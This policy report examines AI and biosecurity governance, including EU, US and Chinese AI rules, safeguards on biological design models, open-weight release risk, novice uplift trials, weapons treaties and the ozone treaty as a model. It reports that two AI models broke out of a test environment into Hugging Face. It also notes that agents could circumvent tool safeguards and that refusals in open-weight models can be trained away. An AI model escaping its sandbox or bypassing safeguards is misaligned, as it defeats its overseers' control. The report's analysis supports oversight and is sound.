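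Enforcement so far has consisted mainly of requests for information. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in dealings with the office, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and says the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could matter a great deal because a regulator can't see from outside whether a company has quietly loosened a filter.

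Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the AI Act's enforcement powers took effect. If it examined a dozen models a year, it would have three people for each, and they would have to cover cyberattacks and loss of control as well as biology. In July, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. 高 writes that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. If the EU depends on developers to tell it about a break-in, it would probably depend on them to report biological misuse too.

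### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. These risks include expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law sets no standard for how good the plan must be. Like DNA providers, developers attest to their own compliance, but they also write the standard they attest to.

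New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, bring it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that both laws now reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York also cut its maximum penalties by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

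New York's and California's rules still differ. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal alert, developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. New York also lets a new office in its financial regulator write further rules, so its requirements could become stricter without another vote.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in revenue would risk a fine of 0.2 percent of that for a violation in California, compared with 3 percent or more in the EU. Publishing the plan may have more effect than the fine, because employees, journalists and rival companies can compare what a developer promised with what it did.

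The revenue threshold leaves a gap. A start-up can release a very capable open-weight model long before it earns $500 million, and a company that gives its model away may never earn that much.

### Voluntary access in Washington

The US federal government does not require AI developers to have biological safeguards. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, less than two weeks after he postponed a signing ceremony over worries that a similar policy would blunt America's technological edge (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

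Under the order, developers may give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days, but they don't have to. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the order applies to "covered frontier models", which the Treasury and two security agencies identify by measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. A frontier model that is strong in biology will usually be strong in computing too, so the test may catch it. But the test would miss a specialized biological model that can't write software.

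The administration had finished the voluntary framework by August 3, according to an official who did not say what it contained (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a further accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes this accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

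At least one developer has asked for more than this. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in June that outside testing for risks such as biological weapons should be mandatory, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

Congress could also weaken the state laws. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes a bipartisan draft bill from around the time of the June order that would set up a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. If the bill overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act before any federal duty began, the United States would have no binding rules on frontier models for a while.

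### China's guidance and plans

China already requires companies that offer generative AI to its public to register their models and pass a security assessment, though the assessment mostly covers the content the models produce for users. Under its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, developers should exclude sensitive data on biological weapons from training. This is more specific than anything in the American or European laws, but it is not binding.

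On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. These standards could in principle cover the decision to release a model's weights. This matters to every other country because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

| Rule | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
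|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test systemic-risk models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | Enforceable since August; first requests for information sent |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and follow it | $1 million per violation | In force since January; no known penalty |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
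| US order of June 2026 | None; developers may offer early access | None | Framework finished in August |
| China's governance framework | None; guidance on training data and other safeguards | None | Legislation promised |

### Biological models outside the rules

These laws were written for chatbots and other general-purpose systems, and they do not cover most biological design tools. Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 AI models in biology, nearly all released since September 2024, and found documented safeguards for 3.2 percent of them. The share was 95 percent among the frontier language models in the survey and 1.4 percent, or roughly 17 models, among the rest.

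For a survey commissioned by Sentinel Bio, Epoch searched academic databases for papers that introduced a model, used AI to sift about 34,000 candidates, and extracted details from those that qualified. Researchers checked by hand every model that appeared to have safeguards, but not every model that appeared to have none, so the survey may have missed a few models with safeguards. It also didn't test whether the safeguards worked.

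The 3.2 percent figure makes the lack of safeguards look worse than it is, because nearly half of the models design proteins or small molecules, and many of those would be of little use to someone who wanted a pathogen. A tool that predicts how tightly a drug binds to its target, for example, may not need a biosecurity filter. The share of dangerous models that have safeguards would be more useful, but the survey doesn't give it. Developers also rarely find out whether their own models are dangerous, since only 2.5 percent of the models came with a documented risk assessment. An Epoch AI survey of an earlier, smaller set of models found safeguards on fewer than 3 percent.

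Most AI models built for biology fall below the legal thresholds. The largest training runs that Epoch AI found for such models used about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold of 10^26. Lowering the thresholds would be an imprecise remedy, because Epoch thinks data limits these models more than computing power does. A small model trained on hazardous data could be more dangerous than a huge one trained on harmless proteins. The EU's AI Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research, which include many academic biology models.

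American research policy has a similar gap. In July 2026 the White House stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, the policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even work to design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" takes part. The policy applies once a project plans to make the agent. An interagency group will monitor the computational work.

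It can also be hard to tell which country's rules apply to a biological model. Universities build most of these models, and of the 865 whose institutions Epoch could identify, 29 percent came from international collaborations. If a Swiss, a Chinese and an American laboratory train a model together, they could publish it from whichever country restricts it least.

### Vetting the users of design tools

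Some researchers want to limit who can use the few biological tools that could do serious harm. Zakaria and colleagues cite calls for tiered access, in which the developer checks users' identities before letting them run the most capable tools. They also mention a "Know Your Scientist" proposal, modelled on anti-money-laundering rules for banks, that would verify the user instead of inspecting each request.

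Filters are hard to apply to biological design tools because the tools' output is hard to judge. A filter can recognise a question about weapons, but a request to improve a protein looks much the same whether the protein is part of a vaccine or a toxin. Among the biology-specific models in Epoch AI's survey that have safeguards, only about 6 percent use filters.

The developer would face the DNA provider's hardest problem, the lack of an agreed test for a legitimate scientist. Like the provider, it would also risk shutting out researchers at institutions it doesn't know. A shared credential, like the one IFP suggests for DNA customers, could work for both checks, so that a scientist in Nairobi wouldn't have to prove her legitimacy twice.

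Vetted access would be a big change for the field. In the survey, 3.8 percent of the models are available only through the developer's servers, while 58 percent come with public code for running them and 23 percent with open weights. Academic biologists publish their tools so that others can check and build on them, and journals often expect them to.

AI agents could also undermine the vetting. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that they might replicate a restricted tool or get around its safeguards. SecureBio found that an OpenAI model could already reproduce published biological tools, which suggests that replication is plausible. If an agent can rebuild a tool from the paper that describes it, vetting the tool's users achieves little unless the agent has safeguards too.

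Restricting data would take effect before a model is trained. The Star reports that the British government is considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions that hold large collections of genome data. Intervening could slow the development of some dangerous models, but it wouldn't restrict data that scientists have already published.

### Why one release matters more than one unscreened provider

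Once people around the world have copies of an open-weight model, no regulator can recall them, even if the developer regrets the release or its government bans the model the next day. A provider that doesn't screen is easier to stop because it has to make and ship every order. Police can investigate it, customs officers can stop its parcels, and it can still close the gap by starting to screen later.

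The weakest-link rule applies more strictly to AI models than to DNA. If 95 percent of DNA providers screened orders, a buyer who picked one at random would usually be screened. But if 19 of 20 developers with equally capable models kept them behind filters and the twentieth released its weights, anyone could download that model and use the capability without the filters. It would be easy to find, since developers advertise their releases.

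Leaving hazardous data out of training is the best available safeguard for a model that its developer intends to release. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, and the open version of ESM3, a protein model, both removed certain viral and other pathogen sequences from the training data. But Epoch AI notes that users can restore a missing ability by training the model further on relevant data, and that there may be technical limits to how far anyone can secure an open-weight model. Restoring the ability takes data and skill, so the safeguard still stops people who have neither.

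The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones in general ability, though the gap could be wider or narrower in biology. This implies that safeguards on closed models mostly delay misuse. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in September, the closed model's filters protect the public for eight months. After that, they still make misuse less convenient but no longer prevent it.

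Some developers decide whether to release a model by asking how much it adds to what people can already download. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Some used the company's Beam model and others used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available, without knowing which one they had. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant.

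Comparing a new model with those already public is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is available. Over many releases, however, this practice allows the risk to grow without anyone deciding that it should. If each new model helps a novice 10 percent more than the last, every developer can call its own contribution small, but after eight releases the help has more than doubled. The practice also allows one country's rules, or lack of them, to set the baseline for everyone else. An American company that compares its model with a Chinese one is in effect accepting whatever the Chinese developer chose to release as its baseline.

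### Trials with novices

How much this matters depends on whether a model without safeguards helps people do dangerous things. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which Chan and colleagues also review. From June to August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the stages of making a virus from a known sequence.

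Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) finished all three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences in the full sample was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

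The models were least useful for work that required exact answers. They often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants with AI thought the AI was less helpful at the end than they had near the beginning.

This result was surprising given AI models' test scores. One of the trial's authors, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), recalls that by early 2025 an OpenAI model had outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. AI also helped novices much more in the computer-only study that Chan and colleagues review. In the laboratory, novices seem to have struggled with the hands-on work and with knowing what to ask.

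The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline suggests. So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would probably have missed the effect. Earlier hands-on studies were mostly shorter or had ten or fewer participants, so they can't settle the question either. Experts in neighbouring fields are a concern as well as novices. Chan and colleagues point out that these experts may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and someone who can already handle cells would avoid many of the problems that stopped the trial's participants.

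The trial used models from mid-2025, so if open-weight models trail closed ones by less than about 15 months, people can now download a better model than the participants used and remove its refusals. Chan and colleagues cite work in which more recent models accurately guided a user through recovering a live virus from DNA that a company had synthesized. No trial as large as the 2025 one has yet shown what a novice can do in a laboratory with a newer model, and that result would be more useful to policymakers than another benchmark.

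### A few developers or many providers

One conclusion is that governments should put most of their effort into screening DNA orders. Someone still has to make the DNA, whoever designed it, and the virus-recovery demonstration began with DNA from a company. Inspectors can test a provider, and one that fails can fix its checks for every later order. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't fix the safeguards for everyone who uses it later.

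National rules may spread across borders more easily for AI models than for DNA synthesis, because only a handful of developers train the most capable models, while there are hundreds of DNA companies. Closed models are a good fit for Bradford's conditions for rules to spread abroad. Their developers want European customers, and training a second model for a laxer market is expensive, so a safeguard trained into the model for Europe will probably reach users elsewhere. Developers could still vary the filters by country, but they have less reason to than a DNA provider that handles each order separately.

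Even among specialized biological models, a few developers have a lot of influence. Epoch AI found that 253 of the models in its survey, about one in five, build on an existing model, and 58 of those build on ESM-2, a family of protein models. If the developer of a popular base model leaves dangerous data out of its training, the models built on it start with the same gap.

The argument that a few states can set terms for everyone is strongest for closed models and weakest for the open ones that do the lasting damage. A company that gives its weights away and sells little in Europe would lose little if it were excluded from the EU market, and the EU would struggle to collect a fine from it. The governments with real power over such a company are those of the countries where it trains its models, mainly China and the United States. China has promised legislation and the United States has chosen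 voluntary rules, so neither has yet set terms for everyone, which is part of the case for an AI treaty.

Even without a treaty, each of those states could usefully require its own developers to test open-weight models for biological risk before release. Developers would test each model with its refusals trained away, because a malicious user would run it that way. The rule would apply to few companies, and it would take effect before release, which is the only time it can work.

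Governments can keep enforcing DNA screening even after a rule on AI models has failed once, but screening isn't ready. If open-weight models are less than 10 months behind closed ones, an ability that appears in a closed model today could be free to download before NSTM-6 takes full effect in October 2027. Safeguards on closed models are therefore worth enforcing, even if they only delay the problem while DNA screening catches up.

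## What the weapons treaties already oblige states to do

Many governments with no rule on DNA orders have promised to keep biological weapons out of private hands. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans these weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, covers toxins made by living things as well as industrial poisons. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. The resolution binds every UN member, including countries that never joined the treaties.

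| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | 189 parties | Almost every state | All UN members |
| Duty concerning private actors | Prohibit and prevent biological weapons | Ensure that toxic chemicals serve only permitted purposes | Adopt effective laws and controls |
| Check | States' own yearly reports | Declarations and inspections | A committee reviews states' reports |
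| Consequence of a breach | Complaint to the Security Council | Loss of treaty rights; referral to the UN | No set penalty |

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties, according to The Washington Times (2025). Article I forbids them to make or keep biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Article IV requires each party to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" such weapons on its territory, which extends the ban to everyone under its control.

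The BWC has no inspectorate to check any of this. Parties are supposed to send each other yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many reports are incomplete or missing. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council did not adopt Russia's proposal for an investigation.

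The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) describes a support unit with three permanent posts and a fourth that lasts until 2027, and proposes expanding it to seven posts. The organisation that enforces the chemical treaty has roughly 500 staff. The BWC unit organises meetings and helps states with their reports. Its job does not include checking whether 189 states enforce their laws, and even seven people could not do that.

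Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports on the negotiations, credits the BWC with helping to prevent the wide spread of biological weapons that many people had feared (CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026)). The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* says Russia and North Korea have active offensive programmes. Both could be right, but neither tells us much about how well states control private buyers.

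Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have tried to add verification before. Negotiations on a binding protocol collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to try again, and its agenda also included national laws. The group failed to finish its work in December 2025. The annual meeting that followed ended on the first of its three scheduled days because the parties could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

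By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text. A deal is further away than that figure suggests, because each paragraph is provisional until everyone accepts the whole document, and a single state can block it. Some of the hardest paragraphs remain unsettled. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out transfer controls, where some states want easier access to biological materials and others want to keep their right to refuse exports. According to CBW Events, Iran and Russia raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification.

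The group's last session is due to run from December 7 to 11, 2026. The annual meeting starts three days later and should set the dates of the 2027 review conference, where parties would consider the group's recommendations. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

Even if states reached an agreement, inspections would not start soon. The October 2025 draft, which delegates have since revised, would set up another working group to design verification measures. The group would report to the review conference after next, expected in 2032, unless parties called a special conference earlier. The draft's part on national laws only encourages states to review and update their rules on dual-use materials and technologies (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and doesn't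 mention DNA orders.

The planned science mechanism looks more useful for screening. Its experts would report to the parties every year and could set up temporary groups on particular subjects, including one to work on a common definition of sequences of concern.

### What chemical inspectors can see

The CWC is an example of a weapons treaty with a proper inspectorate. Its parties must declare the sites that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit many of these sites. They can compare a plant's records with what the state declared, look at the equipment and take samples. A party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another party's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

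The CWC also bars parties from selling chemicals on its two most tightly controlled lists to states outside the treaty, and requires assurances about final use before parties sell those states chemicals on the third list. A country with a chemical industry therefore has a commercial reason to join. The BWC has no comparable penalty for staying out.

A state that violates the CWC can lose some of its rights under the treaty. In 2021 the other parties suspended Syria's voting rights after OPCW investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. Investigators can also examine evidence from a war. The United States (2025) told a UN committee in October 2025 that three OPCW reports had found riot control agents in munitions recovered by Ukrainian forces at the front. Laboratory tests can identify the chemical in a shell, but proving who fired it takes other evidence.

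Some of this extends to biology, because toxins are chemicals. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026), an OPCW expert group that met between 2011 and 2013 concluded that "production by synthesis" should cover any process designed to form a chemical substance. Alexanian and colleagues think this includes nucleic acid synthesis. The expert group also thought that biological methods could make enough of a toxin for a weapon if micrograms of it were lethal.

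That broad definition still doesn't subject DNA providers to inspection. For most organic chemicals that aren't on the treaty's lists, a plant has to declare itself only if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year, and DNA providers ship their product in tiny fractions of a gram.

Biology is harder to inspect than chemistry partly because the quantities are smaller. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material and a plant to make it, whereas a government could destroy a stock of bacteria before an inspection and regrow it from a small sample. The equipment may be the same as in a vaccine factory, and finding a pathogen in a laboratory that studies it does not show whether anyone there intends to make a weapon. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, adds that a biological weapon may be less an object than a workflow of data,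 design tools, DNA synthesis and repeated experiments.

DNA orders are easier to check than laboratories because providers keep records and testers can place their own orders. But a government with a weapons programme could make its own DNA, so inspecting providers would reveal little about what states are doing. Likewise, an inspector searching for a state programme would have no reason to check how carefully a company vets its customers. Even a very good verification system for the BWC would therefore leave most of the screening problem unsolved unless parties also used it to check providers' screening.

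### An AI system to verify the ban

On September 23, 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was surprising given the American record since 2001. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged parties to use the political opening instead of analysing the proposal's details.

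The United States gave few details. In its October statement, it spoke more broadly of "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by someone who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, reports that in December the American delegation gave the working group no paper explaining the idea.

Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno spoke at a lunchtime side event on December 15, 2025. He suggested that AI could help states fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, detect outbreaks earlier and improve the screening of DNA orders. Verification came up only as something AI might "possibly support" later. According to The Trench, the speakers avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system or maintain trust in it. The following March, SIPRI's *Preventing biological weapons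 proliferation* (2026) noted that AI tools were not yet in use even for states' reporting under the BWC and Resolution 1540.

The idea still has some merit. Georgetown Security Studies Review describes a system that would compare states' yearly reports with public and commercial information in many languages and point out omissions, without site visits. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence* adds that models trained on genomes could help distinguish an engineered organism from a natural one, which would be valuable after a suspicious outbreak.

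The BWC has nobody to investigate the laboratories that the system flags. Suppose the system examines 10,000 laboratories, five of which are doing prohibited work, and flags 90 percent of those five and 1 percent of the rest. It would flag about 104 laboratories, about 100 of them innocent, and someone would have to visit them or question their staff. A government that distrusts the United States is also unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American model whose workings it can't examine.

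AI is therefore better suited to helping inspectors than to replacing them. DNA screening is among the most practical uses on DiNanno's list because a provider can ask the customer about a flagged order.

### Resolution 1540 on paper

Resolution 1540 is more explicit than the BWC about private actors. It requires states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that stop non-state actors from making, acquiring or transferring biological weapons. States must also secure related materials, police their borders and regulate exports. A Security Council committee reviews what states report about their laws, but it can't inspect a laboratory or fine a government. It mostly helps match states that need assistance with those that offer it.

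Alexanian and colleagues report that the committee's 2022 review found that 40 percent of UN members, about 77 countries, had export-control lists for biological materials. The resolution had made export controls compulsory 18 years earlier. Some countries without lists may have criminal laws or laboratory rules that meet part of their duty. Customs officers may not enforce every list, so the share of states with working controls is probably lower than 40 percent. The next full review is due in 2027.

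Alexanian and colleagues also looked at the export lists of states where they knew DNA companies operated, including China, India, Japan and the United States. All of these lists covered nucleic acids. But IBBIS's map shows providers in 81 countries, more than had any biological export list in 2022. Unless countries have added lists since then, at least a few of the 81 probably have none.

Controls on sales within a country are much patchier. Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea have domestic lists of dangerous organisms, but the lists Alexanian and colleagues examined don't explicitly include synthetic nucleic acids. A Chinese provider may therefore need a licence to send a listed gene to Nairobi but no similar permission to send it to Shanghai. A malicious buyer can avoid export controls by ordering from a provider in their own country.

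A few countries have closed part of this gap without passing a law on screening. Denmark requires a permit to make or sell listed sequences. Britain requires people to notify the government before they keep or use DNA that can encode an infectious form of a listed organism. France requires permission to produce or transport listed material, including viral sequences that are longer than 800 letters or encode more than three quarters of a viral protein.

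A French provider can obey that rule only by comparing its orders with the listed viruses, so France already has a narrow screening duty in practice. However, the rule's 800-letter threshold is 16 times the one in NSTM-6, so the French rule leaves out many shorter pieces that the American policy would catch.

### Whether the duty to screen already exists

If the BWC or Resolution 1540 already required screening, countries wouldn't need a new treaty to require it. Alexanian and colleagues come close to arguing that they do, concluding that states must control synthetic nucleic acids and should do so through screening. Two of them work for IBBIS, which promotes screening, but readers can check the treaty texts and national laws they rely on.

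The argument works only if the BWC covers synthetic DNA. Article I covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", and a summary of the parties' past agreements adds artificially made agents and their components. A virus built from ordered DNA plainly counts, but it's less clear whether a single gene does, because it can't infect anyone by itself. Even the American list of tightly restricted pathogens covers viral sequences only if they can produce infectious virus. So the argument is stronger for a complete viral genome than for a 50-letter fragment.

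The duty also has to apply to private buyers and sellers, and it almost certainly does. BWC parties have agreed that their national measures should exclude terrorist and criminal use, and Resolution 1540 was written for that purpose.

It is also fairly clear that states must control access to dangerous materials as well as punish misuse. Article IV requires them to "prevent" biological weapons, which a criminal trial after an attack cannot do. Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate controls over related materials", and its definition of those materials includes items on national control lists or covered by multilateral arrangements. Genes on the Australia Group's lists seem to fit that definition.

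The weakest step in the argument is from a duty to control access to a duty to screen orders. Alexanian and colleagues point out that international law bans a use of biological material, not the material itself, and that a malicious buyer won't admit what the DNA is for. A state therefore has to infer intent, most obviously from the combination of what the customer orders and who the customer is. Alexanian and colleagues argue that without screening, a state must either let every order through, which fails to prevent misuse, or restrict every order, which breaks its duty under Article X of the BWC not to hamper peaceful biology.

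But a government could instead license the laboratories that may hold certain sequences, or require a biosafety officer to approve each purchase. Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate" measures in accordance with national procedures, and Article IV requires "necessary" ones, so each state can argue that it has chosen a suitable method. Germany made a similar argument in 2011, when it told a BWC review conference that its existing law on genetic engineering was enough to deter people who wanted biological weapons.

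Resolution 1540 limits this freedom by also requiring the measures to be effective. A country with no providers might meet that test with import rules and licensed laboratories. A country whose providers can sell the genes of a listed virus to any domestic buyer, without anyone checking the buyer or the purpose, would struggle to point to an effective control. If it relied on laboratory licences, somebody would still have to check that the buyer had one, and the provider is well placed to do so.

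Some lawyers might reject the argument at an earlier step, by reading Article I to mean that any peaceful justification, however small, exempts a material from the ban. Nearly every gene has some peaceful use, so on this reading Article X would require states to make the DNA available. Alexanian and colleagues answer that in practice states weigh a material's benefits against the risk of misuse. That is a good answer, since this reading of Article I would also call into question many export controls that BWC parties already apply.

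State practice gives less support for a duty to screen. Treaty law allows interpreters to consider how the parties apply a treaty, and the parties commonly control exports of dangerous genes. But most of the domestic lists that Alexanian and colleagues examined leave out DNA, which suggests that those governments don't think they have a duty to cover it. Even the chapter recommends only that parties recognise screening as "consistent with BWC obligations", which a measure can be without being compulsory.

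The treaties therefore support a narrower duty than the one in the argument. A state must have some effective way to stop private buyers from getting DNA for a weapon, and where providers sell listed sequences, that is hard to do without some check on those orders. The treaties don't specify the minimum sequence length to check, how long to keep records or how to test the software. Applying them to AI models would be harder to justify, because a model isn't a biological agent, a weapon or a means of delivery. The duty to prevent weapons might still cover some of the help a model gives.

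The BWC names no court that could decide the question, so a government that disagrees can carry on as before. Parties could settle part of it with a statement at the 2027 review conference, and some of the groundwork for one exists. Britain told the parties in 2011 that screening was relevant to Article IV, and DiNanno linked it to Articles IV and X in 2025. The Non-Aligned Movement, in a paper on behalf of 127 parties, called for regulation of synthetic biology as long as it didn't hold back developing countries.

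The same concern could block a statement, since review conferences also work by consensus. Iran argued in 2015 that new science must never be a pretext for trade limits, and a scientist in Tehran whose order a European provider refuses may see screening as such a pretext. Parties would be more likely to agree if the statement also promised legitimate laboratories a way to prove who they are and appeal a refusal. The statement would not force any country to act, but officials in India or China who wanted a screening rule could cite their own government's agreement to it.

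## Agreements designed for states that stay out or enforce weakly

Some governments would refuse to join a new agreement on DNA screening, and others would join but do little to enforce it. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known example of an agreement that addressed refusal to join. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has spent decades trying to address weak enforcement.

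### How the ozone treaty attracted members

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap and useful in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam, but they destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. A country that gave them up paid the whole cost but shared the benefit with everyone. Its factories could also move to a country outside the treaty and carry on.

The treaty's trade rules, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, made staying out expensive. Members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. They also agreed to list products containing CFCs, ban imports of those products from non-members, and discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs. But a non-member could keep trading without joining if the members found, from data it submitted, that it fully complied with the treaty's controls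 on the chemicals.

The *1987 Montreal Protocol* gave poorer countries more time and money. Article 5 let developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covered delay their cuts by ten years. China and India still stayed out until members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund. By June 2026 the fund had provided $4.5 billion and approved 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. It pays for converting factories, setting up national ozone offices and training customs officers. Developed countries contribute according to the scale the UN uses for its own budget, the NDC Partnership explains, but seven developed and seven developing countries run the fund together.

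Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026), and members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

### When joining is a state's best choice

The economist Scott Barrett explains this success in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). No world government exists to make states keep their promises, so a lasting agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. In an earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he found that when cooperation would achieve a lot, an agreement that relies only on members' own efforts tends to include only a few countries, because the rest do better by staying out and enjoying the results.

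Trade rules can change that calculation. Suppose 101 identical states could join, and each would lose 10 units more by joining than it would gain in protection from its own effort. Without trade rules, each state always does better by staying out, so none joins.

Now suppose that members stop trading with outsiders, and that each lost trading partner costs a state 0.5. If *k* of the other 100 states have joined, a state that stays out loses 0.5*k* and a state that joins loses 0.5(100 − *k*). Joining pays when

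0.5*k* − 0.5(100 − *k*) > 10, which means *k* > 60

A state gains by joining only if more than 60 others are members, and past that point every remaining state wants to join. A payment of 5 to each new member would lower the threshold from 60 to 55, so a fund and a trade ban reinforce each other.

The difficulty is getting enough countries to join to pass the threshold. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the ozone-depleting substances it controlled, had ratified it, so the first countries to sign didn't have to act alone.

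Outsiders also have to believe that members will stop trading with them, even though doing so hurts the members too. Barrett argues that members had good reason to carry out this threat, because production would otherwise have moved abroad and undone their own cuts. *Non party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* recommends similar trade bans for a treaty on plastics, also to counter free-riding.

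CFCs were an unusually favourable case. A small number of chemical companies made most of them and soon had substitutes to sell. An American government analysis found that the United States would gain from cutting its own use even if no other country did the same. If RAND's estimates are right, the EU might likewise gain from mandating DNA screening on its own.

### The factories that the treaty missed

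Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production of ozone-depleting chemicals and must license imports and exports, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*. People who run illegal factories don't report what they make or get licenses to trade it. Reported production of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, had ended worldwide by 2010, but emissions began to rise in 2013.

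Scientists noticed the rise in CFC-11 emissions because two networks of stations sample the air at remote sites around the world. According to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), the decline in the gas's concentration slowed from 0.8 to 0.5 percent a year. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew, which pointed to a source in the north. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) made the discovery public five years after the rise began.

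Finding the source took another year and measurements from different stations. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used data from South Korea and Japan, downwind of the Chinese coast. Chipperfield and colleagues attribute about 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, plus or minus 40 percentage points. Few other regions have stations close enough to trace emissions like this, so nobody knows where the rest came from.

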